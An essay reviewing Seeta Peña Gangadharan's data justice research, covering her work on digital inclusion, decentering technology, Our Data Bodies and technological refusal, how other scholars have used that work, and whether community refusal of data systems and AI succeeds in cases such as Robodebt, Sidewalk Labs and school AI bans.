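# Seeta Peña Gangadharan's data justice scholarship: its influence and its critics

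## What Gangadharan argues and the research behind it

Seeta Peña Gangadharan is an associate professor of media and communications at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She studies the data that governments and companies gather about people, and how this affects those with the least power to object, including poor people, people of colour and migrants. According to LSE, before she joined in 2015 she wrote a doctorate at Stanford on policymaking at the US Federal Communications Commission, held a fellowship at Yale Law School and worked on internet access and privacy at the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America.

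Several overlapping fields share her subject and start from *datafication*, the turning of more and more of social life into data that institutions collect and act on. *Data justice* treats datafication as a matter of social justice, not only of privacy or efficiency. *Critical algorithm studies* is social research on how algorithms embody and exercise power. *Fairness, accountability and transparency research* is mainly technical work on defining, measuring and reducing unfair outcomes of automated systems. *AI safety* covers research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over advanced ones. Any of these fields can take a *community-centred approach*, in which the people a system affects help define the problem and choose the response.

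Gangadharan has made two proposals in these debates. *Decentering technology*, which she developed with the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, means treating technology as one of many instruments of discrimination, not its source. *Refusal* means saying no to a technology or its terms, alone or with others, in order to decide what should exist instead. She came to both after years of campaigning for *digital inclusion*, the policy of giving everyone internet access and the skills to use it.

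### From promoting internet access to doubting it

In her 2019 TEDxLondon talk, *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*, Gangadharan recalled feeling empowered when she first went online, in a college computer room in 1992. For years afterwards she argued that the internet was like air or water and that everyone had a right to it. She said she still believed this, but that the internet had become a huge industry that predicted people's behaviour from their data and reached them whether or not they chose to go "online".

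Gangadharan had published her doubts well before the talk. In *Digital inclusion and data profiling*, Gangadharan (2012) examined commercial data profiling, in which companies track people online and use algorithms to predict what they will do, alongside a longer history of low-tech profiling of poor and minority communities. She argued that all internet users face surveillance but these communities are more exposed to its harms, and that a policy that brings them online without protection may deepen the exclusion it was meant to reduce. American policy showed little sign of addressing this risk. In 2009 Congress had set up a broadband programme that put about $450 million into public computing and digital literacy.

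In *The downside of digital inclusion*, Gangadharan (2015) reported on eighteen months of fieldwork in 2012 and 2013 with a computer training centre, a senior centre, a social movement organisation and a public library system, all in north-eastern US cities. More than 100 staff took part in discussions, and she observed 17 classes with 40 adult students. She also reviewed a federal online directory of teaching materials. In January 2012, 8 of its 452 resources dealt with privacy and none with surveillance or data profiling. Fourteen months later, 11 of 477 dealt with privacy.

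The students had many worries that the lessons left out. At the training centre, many balked at an exercise in emailing a government official because they feared ending up "on a list", so the staff made it optional. A library user typed a job history and contact details into a "free" résumé service, which asked for money on the last page. The user could not pay and left without a résumé, but the company kept the data.

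The TEDx talk centres on a class exercise in which a web search for a student's name brought up her old arrest record as a top result. Gangadharan's two accounts of the episode differ slightly. In the talk, the student typed in her own name and the realisation dates from 2011; in the article, an instructor ran the search during the later fieldwork. In both versions, the search results presented the woman as a criminal, even though an arrest is not a conviction and American police disproportionately target people of colour.

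In 2015 Gangadharan still saw better policy as the remedy. Most of the people she met could not stay offline, because jobs and benefits had moved online, so she wanted regulators to build privacy into broadband programmes and equip front-line staff to deal with privacy issues. Some learners pushed back. One man gave up on opening a Gmail account when Google asked for a phone number. She grouped such behaviour under "push back and resignation" and found that most of the anxious users felt helpless. Four years later she called the same sort of behaviour refusal, so part of her later theory reinterprets what she had already seen.

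### Taking technology out of the centre

Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, accept that software can discriminate but argue that technical repairs are not enough. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly flags applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. A fairness researcher would choose a measure of unfairness and constrain the software until the gap closed. Gangadharan and Niklas object that people with different views of equality will disagree about what counts as fair, and that fairness researchers rarely say which view they have adopted. Each view also calls for its own remedies, which may be laws, institutional rules or changes in how people treat one another, and engineers can provide few of these. They add that correcting the software leaves in place the older patterns of exploitation and exclusion behind any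 single unfair decision.

Their complaint against data justice is milder, and partly aimed at their own side. Fairness researchers only try to define equality, while data justice scholars ask what it is for and pay attention to social structure. Yet their solutions tend to be ways of governing data, such as participatory design or a voice for citizens in how institutions use their information, so data and technology remain central. Gangadharan and Niklas grant that this focus fills a gap, since legal and sociological theories of discrimination have rarely covered machines. But they write that "'Who' matters as much as 'how'", and the focus on technology leads analysts to follow the newest technique and lose sight of its targets, who tend to be the same people each time.

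They turn to the American philosopher Nancy Fraser for an account of injustice that doesn't center on technology. Fraser holds that in a just society everyone can take part in social life as an equal. *Maldistribution* prevents this when people lack a fair share of income, goods or services, *misrecognition* when a culture treats a group as inferior or suspect, and *misrepresentation* when people have no effective say in political decisions. Fraser gives none of the three priority, and each reinforces the others. Technology is not on the list. It can help to sort, watch or shut out a group, but the reasons for doing so come from hierarchies of class, status and political power.

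The two researchers wanted to know whether anybody outside universities already thought this way. They listed 50 European organisations working on social and human rights, and between August 2017 and March 2018 they interviewed 30 people, mostly senior programme staff, from 28 organisations. The four people in the pilot interviews did not understand or identify with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination". The researchers therefore switched to general questions about technology, data and discrimination, and asked about automation only as a follow-up.

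Fraser's categories fitted much of what Gangadharan and Niklas heard, though unevenly. Maldistribution appeared in an account of migrants from Ukraine and Belarus who struggle to get the national identity number needed for public services in Poland. A mother whose child lacks the number cannot complete the online form for a nursery place and has to plead her case in person, in broken Polish. An example of misrecognition was a register of Roma that Swedish police began for one district and then extended to the whole country, with only a stereotype to justify it. Misrepresentation hardly came up. A few interviewees said that data about marginalised groups could help those groups shape policy, but Gangadharan and Niklas call misrepresentation a blind spot.

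Anti-poverty organisations and groups that defend particular minorities seldom blamed the technology. The researchers say these groups "see through" it to the institution that runs it and the attitudes behind that institution. One interviewee, discussing automated welfare, remarked that employment officials already behaved like computers and sent away anyone who didn't fit the box. People had hoped that the officials were still human. Automation would remove that hope, but austerity and a hostile bureaucracy were there before it.

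Digital rights and consumer groups, by contrast, focused on privacy, mass surveillance and breaches of data protection law, and they spoke of harm to "everyone". One said that privacy can win support across party lines while discrimination is a progressive cause, and added, "we don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism". A similar split occurred earlier in the United States. Media reformers there described concentrated media ownership as a harm to all citizens, and activists from poor and minority communities broke away under the name of media justice.

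The two camps also disagreed about whether to collect data at all. Several anti-poverty and human rights organisations wanted more data about the people they serve, which contradicts the usual picture of marginalised groups as people who want to be left alone. One interviewee said that people of African descent and Muslims push for data collection because officials ignore their situation when there are no figures. Another would accept it only with anonymity, consent and the right of people to choose their own category. A digital rights advocate admitted that the two camps could be "at loggerheads" over this.

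Gangadharan and Niklas think anti-poverty campaigners already have the better approach, which is to begin with the people who suffer discrimination and take up technology where it affects them. So they do not propose to close the gap by teaching these campaigners how algorithms work. Their approach still allows technical and legal repairs, such as anonymity for homeless people in city databases or identity numbers that do not cause trouble for transgender people. It also allows fairness research, provided researchers study the history of the discrimination they model and the side effects of the systems they improve.

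The researchers concede that their 30 interviews were with established professional organisations and not social movements, which may explain the silence about political representation. They also had no groups from southern Europe, though they doubt that this changed much. They acknowledge that the timing may have mattered, since press coverage of algorithmic discrimination had been poor and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook data to sway elections, broke just as they finished. The timing weakens their argument more than they allow, because a campaigner who has never come across an algorithm will give much the same interview as one who has looked past it. The evidence for "seeing through" is good where people described databases they had dealt with, like the Roma register, but weak on automated decisions. The conclusion that unfair machine learning is not the main means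 of discrimination goes further than interviews about campaigners' priorities can support.

### Our Data Bodies

In the European study, Gangadharan interviewed professionals who speak for marginalised people. Her American project, Our Data Bodies, a research and organising collective in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles, spoke to marginalised people directly. Community researchers based in those cities did much of the work: Tamika Lewis in Charlotte, Tawana Petty in Detroit and Mariella Saba in Los Angeles. Gangadharan took part from London. The fifth member was Virginia Eubanks, whose earlier ethnography had shown that poor women in the United States were subject to a great deal of technology at work and in the welfare office, rather than lacking it. LSE notes that part of the project's funding came from a foundation that Facebook set up after losing a class action lawsuit.

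Petty, Saba and colleagues (2018) reported nearly 135 in-depth interviews with residents of the three cities' most marginalised neighbourhoods in *Reclaiming our data*. In her TEDx talk a year later, Gangadharan put the figure at nearly 140. The people she quoted in the talk described how records about them kept affecting their lives. Jill, in Charlotte, had pleaded guilty to writing worthless cheques in 2003 and almost fifteen years later could still find only temporary or contract work. Bebop, in Detroit, had been through foreclosure, bankruptcy and a utility shutoff, and all of it was on file for anyone who might decide whether she could provide for her family. Mika, who lived in public housing in Los Angeles, said that the annual review made tenants "reassure them that you are poor and doing bad" to stay.

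None of these cases requires an advanced algorithm. Criminal records and housing reviews are old tools, which fits the argument for decentering technology well. The team chose neighbourhoods where it expected to find such experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common they are. But they do show how separate records combine in one person's life, which an audit of a single system would miss.

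*Digital defense playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018) grew out of this work. It contains workshop guidelines, group activities, tip sheets and residents' stories, in English and Spanish. Allied Media Projects, a non-profit organisation in Detroit, traces the format to Lewis, who began compiling short tips from what people in Charlotte had said. The central idea, "Power Not Paranoia", came from Saba's work with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and residents of Skid Row. A workshop starts from everyday encounters with the police, the welfare office or a hospital, and the facilitator uses analogies to explain how institutions share data. The group then discusses how to confront data collection in ways that ease the strain of being watched, and how to build collective strength from the conversation. The workshops put far more emphasis on these discussions than on teaching people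 to use software.

### Refusal

By 2019 Gangadharan was asking what it would take to be digitally included "on our own terms", and she found her answer in the three cities. Some people there went to great lengths to correct false records. Some deliberately fed systems misleading information, or left social media to escape targeting and abuse. Others focused on human relationships and sharing resources. In the TEDx talk Gangadharan called all of this refusal, compared it to civil disobedience and urged people with easier lives to learn from it. She said that experts keep responding to the harms of technology with more technology, in the form of fairer algorithms or kinder companies, and that this makes people forget they can reject what they are offered.

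Gangadharan's (2020) *Digital exclusion* turned the idea into political theory. Policymakers normally regard exclusion as a loss. In early 2021, at an online launch of the book that contains the chapter, Data & Society's *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*, she listed the losses: no connection, no skills, commercial tracking, state surveillance, and the inequalities that come with the wealth of the big technology companies. She argues that people also exclude themselves, and that this can be productive. The reasoning again owes something to Fraser, this time to her early writing on "counterpublics", groups that withdraw from a public debate that ignores them. Members can compare experiences and work out what is wrong, then come back with demands and, with luck, turn the power to speak into power over decisions. The chapter's main examples come from Detroit, where organisers and residents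 had refused technologies in this way.

Refusal "does not mean anti-technology", Gangadharan wrote in the abstract of *Digital Exclusion*, an undated University of Cambridge talk, nor does it require people to give up their devices or the internet. They refuse the terms, and aim to decide together what kind of technological world they want to belong to. This also helps to reconcile refusal with the European groups that asked for more data, because an organisation that wants ethnic statistics only with consent and anonymity is bargaining over terms. But this makes the definition very wide. It covers both a campaign against police cameras and a person who quietly stops using Facebook, though only the campaign has an obvious way to change what other people must live with.

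At the launch, an audience member asked who is in a position to refuse. Gangadharan called it a tough question, saying that nobody could home-school a child during the pandemic without broadband. She wondered whether people have a right to refuse at all and what would secure it. Her own fieldwork adds to the difficulty, since the library users of 2012 and 2013 had to hand over their details to get benefits. She was also less hopeful than when she had begun the chapter three years earlier. Opponents of facial recognition in Detroit had met strong resistance from police and politicians, and technology companies had started to offer "participatory AI" and "human-centered" design. She said some of this work was good, but it looked to her partly like an attempt to co-opt refusal, and it drew energy away from communities trying to gain a say over the systems in their schools and streets.

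Gangadharan (2021) addressed AI more directly that April in *Technological refusal*, a talk at the University of Washington. She discussed the resistance of marginalised communities alongside dissent inside the industry, such as the Google employees who walked out over Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. She counted "decolonial AI" and other ethical frameworks as implicit forms of refusal, but then questioned whether they have something in common with what communities do. In November 2026, her LSE profile still listed the limits of ethical frameworks that promise to combat bias in AI as one of her interests.

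## Who has used the work, and for what

Gangadharan was writing about the data profiling of poor communities in 2012, before data justice existed as a field. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) dates the first academic proposals under that name to between 2014 and 2016. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, produced this literature review for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI. Scholars of data justice, algorithms and AI ethics have since cited several of Gangadharan's works for different claims. The Turing Institute adapted an exercise from the *Digital defense playbook* for public sector training. D'Ignazio and Klein thank her in *Data Feminism* (2020), a widely read book on data and power, as one of their five official online peer reviewers.

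That is a respectable case that she shaped the field, but it weakens once one looks at how authors use the citations. They often cite a work just to show that somebody else has made a point. A rough test of a citation's importance is to delete it and see whether the argument around it still stands.

### Data justice

Lina Dencik, who co-wrote one of the founding proposals for data justice, has cited Gangadharan in at least two overviews of the field. In *Data justice*, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) describe how computer scientists turned social justice into "fairness", a property they could compute and build into a system, much as engineers had earlier tried to build in privacy. They then cite Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) on whether technologists have any right to define and rule on claims of justice. This reflects the 2019 article accurately, since it objected that fairness researchers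 rarely say which view of equality they hold. But Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero give the article only half a sentence, and they take up its objection to engineers without its milder objection to data justice scholars, which would have been more awkward to raise in an essay on data justice.

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero make the rest of their argument without the article. To show that justice involves more than a system's technical parts, they quote Algorithmic Ecology, a framework that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wrote with another group, Free Radicals. The coalition's work also fed into the Playbook. Later they write that debate should not "begin and end with the technology itself". This is very close to the argument for decentering technology, but they develop it from a 2018 work by Dencik and two colleagues. They also use Nancy Fraser, though for a different idea, "abnormal justice", where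 people disagree about what justice covers, who can claim it and how to settle the dispute. They cite a 2017 work by Cinnamon and the same 2018 work for the idea's application to data, and both predate the Decentering study. The resemblance between the two projects therefore probably comes more from shared reading than from Gangadharan and Niklas's influence.

Dencik (2025), in *‘Rescuing’ data justice*, cites Gangadharan for two separate claims. One is that sorting people by their data harms marginalised groups most and can stigmatise them. Dencik supports this with Gangadharan's 2015 fieldwork and Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. The 2022 essay cited Eubanks, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin and a paper that Dencik co-wrote for much the same claim, so other sources could easily replace Gangadharan here.

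The other claim is that digital and human rights organisations dominate European debates on data and AI policy, often at the expense of social justice and community groups. Dencik's only source for this is Gangadharan and Niklas's interviews, and the claim supports a larger argument that campaigners have favoured individual rights over problems such as racism and poverty. The interviews are good evidence that digital rights groups and anti-poverty groups see discrimination differently, but weaker evidence about which of them policymakers listen to. Several human rights organisations also agreed with the anti-poverty groups on whether to collect more data, although Dencik puts them with the digital rights groups.

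The 2022 Turing review is harder to square with a founding role. Leslie and colleagues credit the early idea of data justice to Jeffrey Johnson, to Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken, and to Dencik with two co-authors, and say that Linnet Taylor combined their ideas in 2017. Their bibliography includes the Playbook but not the Decentering study, which had proposed decentering technology by name. Yet they make a very similar complaint. They argue that early data justice research was at risk of "tech-focused short-sightedness", because scholars who believe they live in an unprecedented age of data overlook the older patterns of inequality that shape it. They call this belief "data epochalism", a term they adapt from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. They cite Anna Lauren Hoffmann for the charge that the field had become too centred on information.

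In Gangadharan's defence, that history traces the use of the phrase "data justice", so it would tend to miss someone who worked on the same problem as a question of digital inclusion.

### Refusal

James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, study how people respond when governments use algorithms to make decisions and deliver services. Their paper relies very little on Gangadharan's chapter, which they list as one of four sources for "critical refusal". They take their definition from another of the four, an article by Patricia Garcia and colleagues, who describe refusal as an informed way of "talking back" to harmful data practices. James, Hynes and colleagues also trace refusal to Indigenous, anarchist and Marxist struggles, and cite a 2019 Berkeley conference on the subject, held the year before the chapter was published, as a sign of revived academic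 interest.

Her earlier work would have suited the paper better. James and colleagues argue that giving poor communities access to technology can expose them to surveillance, and that advocates of inclusion often overlook this. Gangadharan had made that argument in 2012 and backed it with fieldwork in 2015. But James and colleagues cite Eubanks and Massimo Ragnedda for the point that such communities often experience technology as an extension of systems that discipline them. They quote Benjamin on what inclusion is worth in an unjust society.

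In AI ethics, the clearest use of the chapter is in *Evaluating Refusal*, a short paper by Abramovich and Ma for a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. Abramovich and Ma think that evaluations of generative AI, particularly those that assess its effects on society, assume that companies will keep developing the systems and that everyone will end up using them. They make four arguments, which they call provocations.

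They begin with the philosopher André Gorz's distinction between reforms that do what is practical within a system and reforms that change who holds power. They say most evaluations are the first kind, and may even placate people who would otherwise organise for something better. They want evaluators to examine a system's long-term goals and its effects on people who don't use it. They also object that evaluations strengthen technical experts, because a complaint from an affected community counts only after somebody has measured it. They think evaluators should be ready to trust such complaints without a test.

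The third argument concerns what Abramovich and Ma call "coerced choices", in which people may say no but are penalized for it. They assess whether refusal is a real option with a framework by Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias, which has four elements: whether a person can decide freely, over what period the refusal works, whether it can change anything, and what the person loses by refusing. Suppose a benefits office introduces a chatbot. A conventional evaluator would check how often its answers are wrong or biased. An evaluator who followed this advice would also ask whether a claimant can avoid the chatbot, and what happens to her claim if she does. Gangadharan's library users had to hand over their details online to get benefits, so they would not count as deciding freely under this framework.

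Gangadharan appears only in the fourth argument, that refusal creates something as well as rejecting something. Abramovich and Ma quote her as saying that when marginalised people refuse technologies, "they imagine new ways of being and relating to one another". The line expresses the point well, but a few sentences earlier they quote Benjamin making the same point in a 2016 article on refusal in bioethics. They take even the idea most typical of Gangadharan's chapter, that being without a technology is not always a deprivation, from Sally Wyatt, who wrote in 2005 about people who don't use the internet. One heading in the paper contains the word "decentering", but it refers to decentering the authority of technical experts, an idea that comes from the researcher Chelsea Barabas. Abramovich and Ma credit the concept of refusal as a whole to Indigenous Studies scholars such as Audra Simpson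 and Eve Tuck, and insist that it originated in anticolonial struggle.

So the quotation illustrates the argument, which doesn't depend on it. The paper is also a proposal without a worked example, as its authors acknowledge. They ask evaluators to include refusal but not to rank it above everything else, since it could hinder useful technology.

Later studies have reached similar conclusions from other starting points. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) describes older Korean immigrants who avoid online services that seem emotionally or practically risky and rely on knowledge their community has vetted. The paper calls this "neither passive withdrawal nor simple resistance", because it produces other ways of taking part. Gangadharan reinterpreted her anxious learners in much the same way, but this paper draws its theory from writers such as Solon Barocas and colleagues,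 who treat refusal as an ethical responsibility of practitioners. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes queer artists who will not use generative AI or who take their art off searchable platforms. It explains these choices through José Esteban Muñoz's writing on queerness and through the Luddites, whom it presents as workers who realised that the future on offer wasn't meant for them. The idea that refusal is productive is now common, so a study that shares it with Gangadharan may not have taken it from her.

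### The Playbook in other hands

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook for people who work on AI in the public sector, contains the clearest reuse of Our Data Bodies material. In an activity called "Collective Image", which the workbook says the Playbook inspired, a team splits into groups that spend fifteen minutes discussing what AI is and drawing it. The prompts include who develops AI and whom it affects. Each person then places notes on a diagram to show how they feel about AI and how confident they are that they understand it. At the end of the workshop, they return to the diagram and consider whether AI ethics might help with the negative feelings.

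The Playbook starts from what institutions have done to the people in the room, and is meant to help them act together. In the workbook, participants discuss AI in general, and they may be the ones who will commission the system. Gangadharan complained in 2021 that institutions were absorbing the language of participation, and the workbook looks like a mild case of this. Still, it may do some good to have officials ask early on who their systems affect. Nor is it clear that Gangadharan and her collaborators would object to this use of the Playbook. According to Allied Media, when Tawana Petty, Tamika Lewis and Gangadharan took drafts to an event in 2017, they discovered how strongly the work could appeal to engineers, educators and academics who seldom dealt with social justice.

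Most other mentions of the Playbook are entries in lists. The reading list for LA County Arts' *Intro to Data Justice Workshop* (2025) includes three works by Our Data Bodies, one of them on the surveillance of Amazon workers, along with *Data Feminism* and Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice*. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, includes the handbook by Gangadharan and colleagues in its Just Tech library, and the arts organisation InterAccess lists the Playbook in a database of case studies. These entries show that people who teach and write about data justice know the Playbook, but not how many groups have run its workshops or whether anyone dealt differently with a welfare office afterwards.

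### Dividing the credit

*Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), a collection of cases from around the world, also includes Our Data Bodies. The editors argue in their introduction that activists were practising data justice long before academics named it, and that scholars have largely been catching up. The Playbook fits this account quite well, since its format came from Lewis and its central idea from Saba's organising. Citing it as Gangadharan's work therefore gives her too much credit.

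Sources list the workbook's authors in different orders. The Alan Turing Institute puts Lewis first in its endnotes and Gangadharan first in its bibliography, the Turing review uses a third order, and LA County Arts names only the collective. James and colleagues date the chapter on refusal to 2020, while Abramovich and Ma date it to 2021. A database could easily split one work into several records or credit a shared work to whoever is listed first, so a citation total for Gangadharan would be a poor measure of her own influence.

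Gangadharan's influence is difficult to separate from Eubanks's, since they worked together in Our Data Bodies and both wrote about how data systems treat poor Americans. Other scholars often cite Eubanks's book as their source on that subject. Benjamin published on refusal before Gangadharan did, and supplies more of the argument in both of the papers that cite Gangadharan's chapter. Niklas also contributed separately to this literature, co-writing a 2020 conference paper with Barocas on when not to design, build or deploy a system. The European interview study is the contribution hardest to credit to anyone else, though Gangadharan shares the credit with Niklas.

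Citations also miss some kinds of influence. A peer reviewer can change a book in ways its references don't show, and Gangadharan may have done so with *Data Feminism*. Most of the residents who attended the workshops in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles don't write journal articles, so citation indexes won't show what they took from the Playbook.

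## Can refusal and community-led action work at scale?

Advocates of refusal argue that the usual reforms try to improve a system without asking whether it should exist. James and colleagues make this argument about two popular reforms, wider access and greater transparency. New York City, for example, presented the LinkNYC kiosks that replaced its payphones as free, fast wi-fi for poorer neighbourhoods. James and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green, who says the real goal was to collect data from people's devices and make money from it. Wider access only lets the kiosks collect data from more people. Transparency can help people understand how a system uses their data, but a person who understands how a government algorithm works may still be unable to leave the service or overturn the algorithm's decision.

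James and colleagues use "refusal" to mean a lasting, collective challenge to an institution, not just an opt-out button. People may need to stay involved with the institution to sustain that challenge ("Refusal is not absence"). But James and colleagues admit that they have not found widespread refusal of this kind in social welfare, the focus of their paper. That is a serious gap for Gangadharan too, because many of the people she writes about depend on public services.

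### Who can afford to refuse

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an especially hard case for refusal. From 2016 the government used an automated system to identify welfare overpayments and recover the money. The system relied on inaccurate averaging, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe the debt. According to James and colleagues, people who didn't respond could lose part of their income or face private debt collectors. Appealing was not much safer, because the agency automatically took money from former claimants while still considering their appeals. Redden, Brand and colleagues point out in *Automating Public Services* (2022) that the scheme ran for nearly four years even though official reviews, journalists and campaigners had made the harm clear. Legal challenges eventually stopped it.

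Zong and Matias's *Data Refusal From Below* (2023) offers a way to compare cases like this, which Abramovich and Ma later borrowed for AI evaluations. Zong and Matias write from the standpoint of the people who refuse, and cite Gangadharan's chapter among their sources on refusal. They describe any refusal by four facets: autonomy (how it accounts for individual and collective interests), time (whether it reacts to past harm or prevents future harm), power (how far it makes change possible) and cost (what refusers lose, and whether they can reduce or share it).

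Someone who contested a Robodebt demand was at a disadvantage in four ways. Claimants each had to dispute their own debt, usually through a cumbersome online portal, so the process did not advance their shared interest in ending the scheme. They could only react, since the government had already calculated the debt. A successful appeal might cancel that debt but would leave the system running. The claimant also bore the whole penalty for refusing to comply.

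The #BlockSidewalk campaign in Toronto was in a much better position. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, launched a plan to turn a dockside area into a "smart" district, with standard mounts in public spaces for sensors and other devices. About 30 residents formed a campaign against it, which grew to include many organisations and more than 1,000 people. They acted together, before the company could build the district, and they did not depend on Sidewalk Labs for rent or food. Privacy safeguards would not have satisfied them, because they also objected to a private company controlling part of the city. One activist said the aim was to "put No on the table".

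The four facets have no scoring system, so they can't be used to decide how much power would make up for a high cost. But they do show that, awkwardly, refusal in these two cases was easiest for the people who depended least on the institution they were refusing.

Even people with no benefits at stake find it hard to refuse alone. In *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which 47 people kept diaries while they tried to find out what online platforms knew about them. One wrote to a platform for months without success and asked, "What could I have done: Refused?" Their inquiries took time and near-expert knowledge, and sometimes a degree of privilege.

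The same chapter describes the Top400, a youth crime prevention list in Amsterdam. The city used a data model to help select 125 children who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. It advised its staff not to use the word "algorithm" with parents who asked why their child was on the list. Mothers feared that speaking out would bring more stigma and reprisals. A documentary maker, a human rights lawyer and the researcher Fieke Jansen began to investigate together. Jansen concludes that teaching people about data is not enough without collective power.

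The best reply to the objection that refusal is risky is that other people can do some of the refusing. James and colleagues mention strikes by Swedish workers that ended plans to automate decisions about social benefits. The workers took a risk that stood to benefit claimants. This is a promising model, but it makes claimants rely on allies whose interests may differ from theirs. A union might fight automation to save jobs without objecting to harsh rules for claimants.

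Gangadharan's own position is open to this objection, which she conceded when she called the question of who can refuse a tough one. The collective refusal she describes can partly answer it, since a group can share the risk. But she also counts individual acts as refusal, such as leaving social media or giving false information, and these do not spread the risk.

### What campaigns have changed

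Sidewalk Labs left Toronto in May 2020, after more than a year of campaigning, and cited business concerns related to the pandemic. James and colleagues treat the withdrawal as a success for #BlockSidewalk. They may be right, but both sides had reasons to favor their own explanation, since a company would rather blame a pandemic than its opponents and a campaign needs victories to keep its supporters. The opposition may also have slowed the project until the pandemic ended it, and the timing alone doesn't show how much the campaign contributed.

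With support from the foundation Carnegie UK, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab used expert contacts and keyword searches in 2020 to look for automated government systems that had been paused or cancelled. They found 61, of which 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe including the UK, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were in policing and law.

Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that appeared to come before any use, mostly of facial recognition, although some police forces may already have tried the technology. Each case could have several causes:

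| Factor in the decision | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency's concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |

These figures give some support to the case for community-led action. Protest or criticism played a part in over 40% of the cases, and in nine of them city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning. One of the twelve detailed case studies, on the Los Angeles police, is especially close to Gangadharan's work. The department stopped using the predictive policing programmes LASER in 2018 and PredPol in 2020, after years of use. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, whose organising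 fed into the *Digital defense playbook*, had sued the department over its data policing, but the inspector general had also reviewed its use of predictive policing.

The figures cannot show how often protest succeeds, because Redden and colleagues did not look for systems that stayed in use despite protests. The most common reason for cancellation also falls well short of refusal. An agency that drops a fraud detector because it makes mistakes may buy a better one without asking why it watches benefit claimants so closely. James and colleagues still count local governments that abandoned such systems as examples of refusal, though they concede that the link to refusal was not intentional.

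Redden and colleagues also found that the public often learned about a system only from the press, and they recommend public registers of government algorithms. People can't organise against a system they have never heard of, so this finding weakens the contrast that James and colleagues draw between transparency and refusal.

A newer study, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), does include failures. It compared 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI, and found that a strong coalition could not make up for a lack of enforcement or of a workable alternative to the system. In 2020 the UK government quickly abandoned an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams because the harm was obvious and teachers' assessments could replace it. In Idaho, people who challenged a formula for setting Medicaid budgets won a replacement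 in a 2017 settlement, but the state had not fully introduced it by 2026.

Pi and colleagues also found that campaigns struggle when the harm is still in the future and the demand threatens an institution's core interests. Refusing before the harm occurs may take the least effort, but people then have the least evidence to offer. The early bans on facial recognition show that they can still win. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented public disputes and left out quiet evasion, so their findings apply to organised campaigns and offer little evidence about the more private behaviour that Gangadharan calls refusal.

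Policymakers can also accept a complaint but change what it means. Niklas and Dencik (2024), in *Data justice in the “twin objective” of market and risk*, studied European Union policy documents and public consultations on AI from 2017 to 2023. Niklas had earlier written with Gangadharan on decentering technology, and this paper applies a similar concern to lawmaking. Discrimination moved from the margins of the AI debate to the mainstream over those years, but policymakers treated it as an unavoidable risk of AI that came from particular uses and technical features. They expected procedural safeguards to manage it, with help from a market in trustworthy AI.

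The EU's AI Act follows this approach by sorting uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans uses at the highest level, which is a form of refusal. But Dencik argues that policymakers look for risks to people's rights mainly in the technical features of AI systems. This favours procedural safeguards, such as impact assessments, and technical fixes, such as collecting more data or correcting bias in algorithms. Niklas and Dencik warn that this may limit and weaken criticism. Their warning is plausible, but a safeguard can help the people it covers even if it doesn't address the wider injustice. Gangadharan and Niklas themselves allowed for such repairs in 2019.

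The largest recent refusals of AI have come from school administrators. On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a ban on AI learning tools for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium on AI for all students on district-owned devices. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that New York's ban affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of its enrolment. The city said it would turn off the generative AI in roughly 38 products and drop any product whose AI it could not disconnect, which is bargaining power that no neighbourhood workshop has. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also offered to work with companies until they met the city's standards, so New York was partly refusing the companies' terms, much as Gangadharan recommends.

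In *Refusing Educational Technology*, Shah, Stroupe and colleagues use the term "administrative refusal" for school leaders blocking or delaying a technology until they know whether it does more harm than good. They argue that teachers can refuse too, by teaching students that they may go without a technology or by working around an order to use it. But teachers have less power to refuse than school leaders and face more risk, since they could be reprimanded or lose their jobs.

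Parents' worries led to both bans but did not give parents control. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parent Union, complained to Klein that "Parents were promised a voice and got a policy handed to them". Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that is wary of AI, thought the city had not gone far enough, because it only recommended screen-time limits for older children and would try out AI on high school students. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education non-profit Digital Promise, objected that richer children would learn to use AI at home and poorer ones would fall behind. Gangadharan herself made a similar case for digital inclusion for years.

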